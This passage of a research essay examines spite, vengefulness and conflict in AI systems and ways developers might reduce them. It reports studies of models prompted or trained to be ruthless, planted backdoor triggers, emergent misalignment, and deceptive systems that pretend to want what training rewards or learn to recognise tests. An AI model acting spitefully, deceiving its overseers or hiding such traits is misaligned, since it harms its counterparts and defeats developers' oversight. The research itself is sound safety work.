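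At the lowest level of D, the models chose the even split 91 percent of the time, and at the highest level, 17 percent. Among people, whose D was measured by questionnaire, the share fell from 90 to 34 percent. A short description of a character can therefore change a model's offers more than a real difference in personality changes a person's.

Responders hardly followed the pattern. They accepted an offer of €8 in 69 percent of cases at the lowest level of D, 92 percent at the middle level and 75 percent at the highest. Five of the 17 models always accepted.

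The prompts did not ask for spite, so the results don't show that models resist instructions to be spiteful. The harshest prompt described someone "willing to inflict harm or manipulate others for personal gain", and such a person gains nothing by rejecting €8. A player with generalised spite would reject it if σ were above 1/4, the same threshold as for the earlier offer of $2 out of $10. To test whether a model follows instructions to be spiteful, the experimenters would have to tell it to value the other player's loss.

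Ferraz and colleagues attribute their results to the prompts, not to genuine motives. The results still matter because a company could give its negotiating agent a ruthless character in a few words, and the agent's counterparts would face the same offers whether or not it had motives of its own.

A model may also turn hostile in an argument without being told to be ruthless. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* reports a study by Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper, who asked "ChatGPT 4.0" to join five real disputes over parking spaces. They gave it the context and what the people had said at each turn. The model often began with sarcasm. As the disputes continued, it produced insults, swear words and threats, and in several cases it was ruder than the people had been.

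The university's claim that AI systems can learn to seek revenge goes beyond what this test showed. The model was playing a part in an argument someone else had started, it gave up nothing by insulting anyone, and no driver lost anything. The study gives more reason to worry about the effect of conversation history. According to the researchers, the earlier exchanges in the dispute overrode the model's trained politeness, so a model that is polite at the start of a tense negotiation may not stay polite.

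### What training can change

Macé and colleagues worried that a model could learn to harm others in one setting and then do so elsewhere. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, tested whether selfishness could spread in a similar way. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to maximise a model's score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and was then consistently more selfish than before training in the dictator game, in a test of how people weigh their own payoffs against others', and on a questionnaire about narcissism.

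A selfish model and a spiteful one would earn the same reward by defecting, so the training could have produced either. Jiao and colleagues describe the shift in later tests as towards "selfish and individualistic" behaviour, which suggests that the training produced selfishness.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models against copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, rewarding each player only for its own payoff. The training made the models greedy, and average rewards fell to the level that greedy players get. The trained agents could also exploit more advanced closed models.

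The models had probably read about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Piche and colleagues left out its name and called the two choices A and B. The models were also greedy in less familiar games, so they probably weren't only repeating what textbooks say about one famous game. But greed is the expected result of rewarding a player for its own payoff. These experiments don't reproduce selection by rank, which could favour giving up points to hurt a rival.

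Training can also change behaviour that seems to have nothing to do with the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on narrow material, such as insecure computer code, could become toxic on other subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In a related experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions then produced hate speech and harmful stereotypes. Other researchers have linked such changes to features inside the model that represent a bad persona, a set of undesirable tendencies that the model can display together.

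Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to produce such personas directly. The "dark triad" is narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). The researchers answered psychological questionnaires as someone with these traits would, then trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the answers. Some training sets contained only 36 items. The next table compares the original models with those trained on all the questionnaires together.

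| Measure | Original models | "Dark" models |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 72% |
| Endorse harm that no standard moral theory would accept | 22% | 44% |
| Lies told for gain, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| Truthful answers that help someone else, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.31 |

As a control, Lulla and colleagues also trained "light" models on the opposite answers. On a different questionnaire about the dark triad, these models scored 1.89 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for the original models, while the dark models' scores rose. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, the effect depended on what the answers said and not just on the extra training.

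The dark models also reported more pleasure at other people's pain, which is the result most relevant to spite. But a model trained to answer one questionnaire as a nasty person would will probably answer a similar one the same way. The models' lies and their answers to moral dilemmas are better evidence that the effects of the training spread beyond questionnaires. Neither shows spite, though, because the lies increased the liar's own payoff and the model gave up nothing by endorsing harm. None of the tests measured whether a dark model would give anything up to hurt someone.

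These experiments show that hostile-looking behaviour can spread from a small amount of training. But the researchers chose their data or rewards to push the model in a particular direction, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces this behaviour.

### From moves to motives

By Taylor's standard, a system has a preference only if it acts on that preference across a wide range of contexts, so consistent choices within a single experiment are not enough. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. In its experiment, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B divided points between themselves and another player 25 times, at different exchange rates. The researchers then scored how closely the choices fitted some fixed utility function, with 1 as a perfect fit. GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.999,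 while people in similar experiments average between 0.860 and 0.967.

Assigning the models a persona, such as an occupation, left these scores unchanged but, across the study as a whole, significantly changed the models' preferences. A model can therefore choose like a near-perfect utility maximiser even though its utility function depends on the persona in the prompt. The results also changed in about half of the games when the models chose from a list of answers instead of writing their own. A precise estimate of σ from one prompt could therefore be of little use for predicting the model's behaviour under another.

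Disabling parts of a model or changing the story around a game can also change the model's choices. Roberts and colleagues randomly disabled small parts of several open models from 2023 and 2024. Gemma and Llama-2 then stopped reliably preferring options worth more points, while Mistral and Solar continued to do so. Solar, Mistral and Llama-2 preferred to cooperate when the Prisoner's Dilemma was about a shared air conditioner, but all the models leaned towards self-interest when it was about life support. People also cooperate less when the stakes are high, so the models may have learned this shift from people.

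The software that runs the game can also make models look hostile. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 with a program that records a defection if it can't read a model's answer after one retry. If this happened with 2 percent of answers, about a third of ten-round games between two models would contain at least one defection that neither had chosen (own calculation). A partner using tit-for-tat would then retaliate, making the record look like a feud.

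The possibility that a model recognises the game is harder to rule out. Affonso gave the choices random labels, and Li and Shirado did not tell their models that a public goods game would be repeated, partly because the models might have read that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. A capable model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. It could then copy the choices it has read that people make, or make the ones it expects the experimenter to approve of, and neither would show how it acts when a real rival is in its way.

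Looking inside a model can help separate its preferences from its expectations. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* estimates the probability a model assigns to its opponent always cooperating, updating the estimate after each sentence of the model's reasoning. A model that defects because it expects betrayal is acting defensively. If it defects while expecting its opponent to keep cooperating, it is either greedy or hostile, and only a game in which defecting leaves the model worse off than cooperating can tell these apart.

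A more convincing test would hide such a game inside an ordinary task. For example, researchers could give an AI agent a budget to finish a customer's computing job, and let it spend some of that budget either to delay another customer's job without speeding up its own, or to help the other customer for the same price. Unlike points in a game, the budget would matter to the task. If the agent paid for delays under many different wordings of the task, and did so less often as the price rose, spite would be a plausible explanation. If it paid to delay a customer only when that customer's agent had deliberately cheated it, and not when the other agent had caused the same loss by accident, vengefulness would be more likely.

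## Whether and how to make AI systems less conflict-prone

Macé and colleagues argue that developers should try to prevent spite even if they fail to align an AI system in other respects. An agent usually protects its preferences, because it would pursue different things if they changed. A system that starts out without spite may therefore stay that way and avoid some destructive conflicts for as long as it exists. This argument assumes that preferences last, that developers can shape them in a partly misaligned system, and that less spite means less harm, and there are reasons to doubt each assumption.

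### Would the effect last?

An AI system has reason to keep its preferences only as long as changing them would make it worse off. Miller and colleagues' work suggests that a system without spite might make itself vengeful to deter attackers. If so, training spite out of a system would only delay the problem, at least where rivals can see what the system wants.

Taylor points out that a fully aligned system would probably remove its own spite if its operator didn't want it. An operator who did want a spiteful system would be reluctant to let anyone make it less spiteful. Technical work on spite therefore matters most for misaligned systems, which are also the hardest for developers to influence. It may also matter for an aligned system that gets into a dispute before it has had time to examine its own motives.

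Publicity could also do harm. Someone who wants a vengeful AI as a deterrent can learn from research on how vengefulness arises, and later models may be trained on stories about spiteful AI systems. This risk is speculative, but Lulla and colleagues' small training sets suggest that making a model vengeful might take little data. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing tests and safeguards more freely than training data.

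### Can developers shape a misaligned system?

Whether and how to make AI systems less conflict-prone depends partly on whether the order in which they learn things affects their final preferences. Macé and colleagues call this effect path dependence.

If training is highly path dependent, a system starts with rough motives that happen to earn reward, such as harming whoever gets in its way. Some of these later develop into a coherent goal. Once the system understands its training, it behaves well so that it is deployed with that goal intact. Developers then have to act early and predict both which motives their training will produce and what goal those motives will turn into. The second prediction may be impossible, since a system with many harmful early motives could end up with a harmless goal, or the reverse.

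If path dependence is low, a system's motives early in training don't affect its final motives. Those depend on what training rewards and on which solutions neural networks tend to find. Rewarding less spiteful behaviour should then produce a less spiteful system, as long as the system comes to want what the reward measures. But networks may tend towards deception, in which a system wants something else and earns reward by pretending to want what is rewarded. Many different goals would motivate the same pretence, so changing the reward might not change the goal.

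In *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) sees some hope in this last possibility. If a deceptive system would behave equally well in training whether it wanted only paperclips or also wanted to hurt others, the reward does not determine which it wants, and a small influence might. A system may also use some of the same internal machinery for its real aims and for its pretence, so training that changes one could change the other.

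Stastny tested whether training can alter misbehaviour that never occurs during that training. As a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour, Stastny taught GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, then trained it to write in lowercase on prompts without the trigger. In one version, the trigger still worked every time, but about half of the meows were in lowercase.

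In a later experiment on a more important behavior, Stastny's team taught three open models to answer dangerous requests helpfully when they saw a trigger. The team then trained the models, without the trigger, to prefer refusals over useless answers, and useless answers over useful ones. After this training, the models gave considerably fewer of the most harmful answers when they saw the trigger, while ordinary training to refuse had barely any effect.

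This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can make a hidden flaw less dangerous without finding it. But the team had planted the flaw, and in other runs the training erased it. Stastny also expected a cruder control, which ranked refusals in German above harmful answers, to work well, because training a model on text it would rarely write can change its behaviour very broadly. A spiteful goal could be much harder to change if a capable system had developed it by itself and was trying to hide it.

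### Changing what training rewards

The simplest measure is to score each system on its own points instead of its lead over its rivals, so that harming a rival no longer raises its score. A system that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 3, as in the earlier example, then lowers its score by 1. If each system also receives half of its rival's points, the same attack lowers its score by 2.5 (own calculation).

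Scoring systems by their own results still rewards spite that makes rivals give way. In the earlier output game, a firm with a known spite coefficient (σ) of 0.5 earned 17.6 instead of 16, while its rival's earnings fell from 16 to 11.8. Adding half of the rival's profit to each firm's reward solves this, because the spiteful firm then gets 23.5 and a selfish one gets 24. Adding only a tenth isn't enough, since the spiteful firm still gets 18.8 and the selfish one 17.6 (own calculation). Developers would have to work out how large the share should be for each task, since it will vary.

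Macé and colleagues also suggest leaving games like Chicken out of training and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. They would keep zero-sum games that a safety method such as debate depends on. Without Chicken, however, a system might face its first real standoff after deployment, with no experience of backing down.

Developers of systems that imitate people can filter out vengeful demonstrations or tell demonstrators when not to retaliate. This should help with obvious cases, but a filter can't catch everything that makes a model hostile. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some malicious answers to unrelated questions, although its training data contained nothing harmful.

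Developers can also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise the system for acting spitefully in them. For example, they could have a rival cheat, apologise and return what it took, then check whether the system still accepts a loss to hurt the rival. However, the system may learn to recognise such tests. Macé and colleagues add that researchers still need good ways to tell spite from justified punishment, and evidence that these measures don't make systems much less competitive.

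### From measuring traits to steering personas

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote their proposal at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. In 2024 the group planned to measure traits that make conflict more likely. Taylor's agenda for this work covered spite, vengefulness, risk-seeking and a tendency to punish too harshly. One project was to train models to be spiteful in simple versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and see whether the spite spread to other settings.

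The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page now marks that agenda as superseded. Its 2026 replacement, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, deals more with how malicious traits emerge and how to steer them. It also covers systems that might want to cause suffering outside any conflict, so it gives more weight to sadism. It focuses on personas because, if a model has learned from human writing that certain traits go together, training that brings out one may bring out the rest.

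This approach could fail because advanced systems might have personas too alien for humans to understand intuitively, as the Center on Long-Term Risk conceded in an earlier explanation of its strategy. Strong optimisation might also produce certain tendencies whatever persona a model starts with. For example, if training reliably rewarded spite, an initially kind persona might make little difference.

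**Persona vectors.** One way to steer a persona is to change a model's internal activity. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers compare the model's average activity when it shows a trait with its average activity when it doesn't. The difference is the persona vector. Developers can subtract this vector while the model writes to suppress the trait, or measure it for warning that the trait is appearing.

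The vector closest to spite is usually called "evil". *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds it using prompts that tell the model to seek and enjoy human suffering, which is closer to sadism than to spite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts a model's evil answers into types and finds that attacks in response to a challenge are rare. Suppressing "evil" might therefore do little to reduce vengefulness. To find a vector for spite, researchers could compare a model that wants a rival to lose with one that only wants to win.

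Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait, so the data puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three small open models with data that encouraged either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89 to 100 percent on the measure of the trait. The strongest steering reduced sycophancy to between 28 and 76 percent, but left hallucination at 70 percent or more.

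Steering also changed how the models responded to dangerous requests. With the hallucination vector, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer out of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61 to 22 percent. Much of this drop probably came from reversing earlier damage, since the hallucination data seems to have weakened the model's refusals. With the sycophancy vector, the share rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, though a different safety test showed a slight improvement. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes may be noise. Their results still show that a developer who steers a model against spite should also check for changes in other behavior, such as its responses to dangerous requests.

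**Inoculation prompting.** Tan and colleagues' method changes the training data instead. They begin each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave out the instruction when they use the model. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." The resulting model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

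They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment, including the one about unpopular tastes. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes malicious-looking examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

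A developer could try inoculation on negotiation transcripts that contain both skilful bargaining and vindictiveness. If the training examples included an instruction such as "You enjoy your rivals' losses", the agent might learn the skill without the spite. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, but they found side effects that would matter here. Some prompts brought the unwanted behaviour back, including one that mentioned only writing code. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less. A negotiating agent could likewise seem harmless until a customer told it to be tough, or could lose some of its skill along with its spite.

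The Center on Long-Term Risk has since worked on these problems. In one 2026 method, developers give the instruction only with doubtful examples and train on clearly safe ones under varied ordinary prompts. This reduced the leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data, even when only 5 percent of the examples were clearly safe. Another method replaces the instruction with a removable add-on that carries the bad trait during training. It caused fewer surprising relapses than inoculation prompting, but the Center warns that the size of its overall advantage is uncertain.

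### Would a less spiteful AI get worse deals?

An AI system can win a better settlement if its rivals know it is spiteful, so removing its spite could leave it open to exploitation, depending on how those rivals respond.

In the earlier dispute with even odds, A makes one final demand, and only B knows B's cost of fighting, which lies between 0 and 0.2. B is an AI system with a σ of 0.5, and its developer is considering reducing σ to 0. The table shows the results before and after the change (own calculation).

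| How A responds | A's demand | Chance of a fight | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees the change and adjusts | 0.50 → 0.55 | 25% → 25% | 0.494 → 0.456 |
| A still thinks B is spiteful | 0.50 → 0.50 | 25% → 0% | 0.494 → 0.500 |
| A never took B's spite into account | 0.55 → 0.55 | 62.5% → 25% | 0.442 → 0.456 |

Macé and colleagues reply that rivals will often not notice or respond to the change. In the table, B then gains and there is less fighting, but B's possible gain is small compared with its possible loss. If A keeps believing that B is spiteful unless it notices the change, B loses on average once the chance of A noticing exceeds about 14 percent.

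Advanced AI systems may be very good at noticing whether a rival is spiteful. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that they could run faithful simulations of each other. Suppose A can see both B's spite, σ, and B's cost of fighting, which is 0.1. A then demands the most that B will accept, which is 0.533 if σ is 0.5 and 0.60 if σ is 0. There is no war in either case, so removing B's spite only reduces B's share by 0.067 (own calculation). The reply that rivals won't notice the removal is therefore weakest for the systems that can inspect each other best.

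Macé and colleagues also reply that their measures will probably make the most difference to misaligned systems. If B doesn't share human values, people lose little when it gets a worse deal. The objection remains serious when B is aligned and A isn't, because A's gain then comes at people's expense.

If A can inspect B, however, B could get the better deal without spite by visibly committing to reject any demand above 0.533. This protects B equally well without making it want A to suffer, and B can design the commitment to lapse if it rests on a mistake. But incompatible commitments remain a danger, as DiGiovanni notes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*.

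### Punishing without valuing harm

A system without spite still needs to be able to punish. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to use punishment to deter bad behaviour, and never out of a desire for the offender to suffer.

Suppose a rival gains 10 by stealing computing time, and the victim catches the theft 80 percent of the time. Any penalty above 10/0.8 = 12.5 makes the theft unprofitable. If the victim loses 0.2 for each unit of penalty it imposes and only wants deterrence, it has no reason to go much above 12.5. A victim with a σ of 0.5 also values each unit of the rival's loss at 0.5, so it gains 0.3 from every further unit and will keep raising the penalty until it runs out of means (own calculation).

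It is harder to get a victim without spite to punish at all. Once the theft has happened, the victim may gain nothing by spending 2.5 on a penalty, and the thief can foresee this. One solution is to give the system an "updateless" policy of doing whatever it would have been best to commit to before the theft. Macé and colleagues consider this right in principle but warn that it may be hard to train, especially in systems that developers barely control.

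In 2020, Clifton and Riché designed simple learning algorithms that follow a plan for the joint benefit and punish a counterpart when they detect it departing from the plan. The algorithms are not designed to value the harm this punishment causes. In two simulated social dilemmas, they cooperated with each other and avoided exploitation by others.

Developers could test a more complex system by offering it a substitute for punishment. For example, a thief might hand over a deposit that it would lose if it stole again. If the deposit deters theft as well as punishment does, a system that wants only deterrence should accept it, while a vengeful one would still want to punish the thief. Taylor also proposes studying whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. If it does, developers may accidentally make a system vengeful when they try to protect it from bad deals.

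### Making threats less harmful

Developers can try to limit the damage when bargaining fails, even if they can't change what other systems want. One proposal is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will direct threats at that goal instead of at something that matters. In Baumann's example, a person who fears death threats comes to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An enemy can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody dies if the enemy carries out the threat.

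*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob's business leaves a local market. Bob has told his AI agent to treat a threat to burn $100 just as seriously, so Alice can make that threat instead.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $500, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in to 60 percent of such threats. Without the surrogate goal, Bob expects to lose 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $700. With it, he loses nothing when Alice burns her money, so he expects to lose $300. Alice does equally well either way, because she wins the market 60 percent of the time and otherwise spends $100 (own calculation).

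Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. If she thinks it will give in less often to the new threat, she will go back to the advertisements. As Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides may also not know exactly how attractive each threat is. If the advertisements really cost Alice only $80, she will prefer them to burning $100.

Spite makes surrogate goals less effective, because a spiteful Alice wants to hurt Bob and burning money doesn't hurt him. If her σ towards him is 0.05, the harm from the advertisements is worth $50 to her. Bob could compensate by having his agent take a threat to burn $50 as seriously as a threat to buy $100 of advertisements, but then threatening him becomes cheaper (own calculation).

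Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation can treat the two kinds of threat alike. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which a model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects because it changes the model's response only when it detects a surrogate threat.

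In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The experiment also tested only the target's side, so it doesn't show that a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Another kind is a simulated war. Suppose two sides have each committed to demanding 0.55 of a prize, and a real war would leave each with an expected 0.40. If they agree to simulate the war and give the winner the undamaged prize, each expects 0.50. Two spiteful sides would also agree to this if each has a σ below 1, because each gains 0.10 and the other's gain offsets only σ × 0.10 of that (own calculation).

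Making conflict less destructive can encourage agents to demand more. If a real war is worth 0.40 to B, B will accept 0.45. If failed negotiations lead only to a simulated war worth 0.50 to B, B will hold out for more. A would have received 0.55 without the arrangement, so it has reason to refuse to take part. DiGiovanni therefore looks for arrangements in which each side demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined. The agents would need to verify this, which may be possible if they can read each other's code.

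Developers could also accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but a system that can't reach any humans during a conflict would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. It would need careful limits, because a misaligned system could claim that the exception applied.
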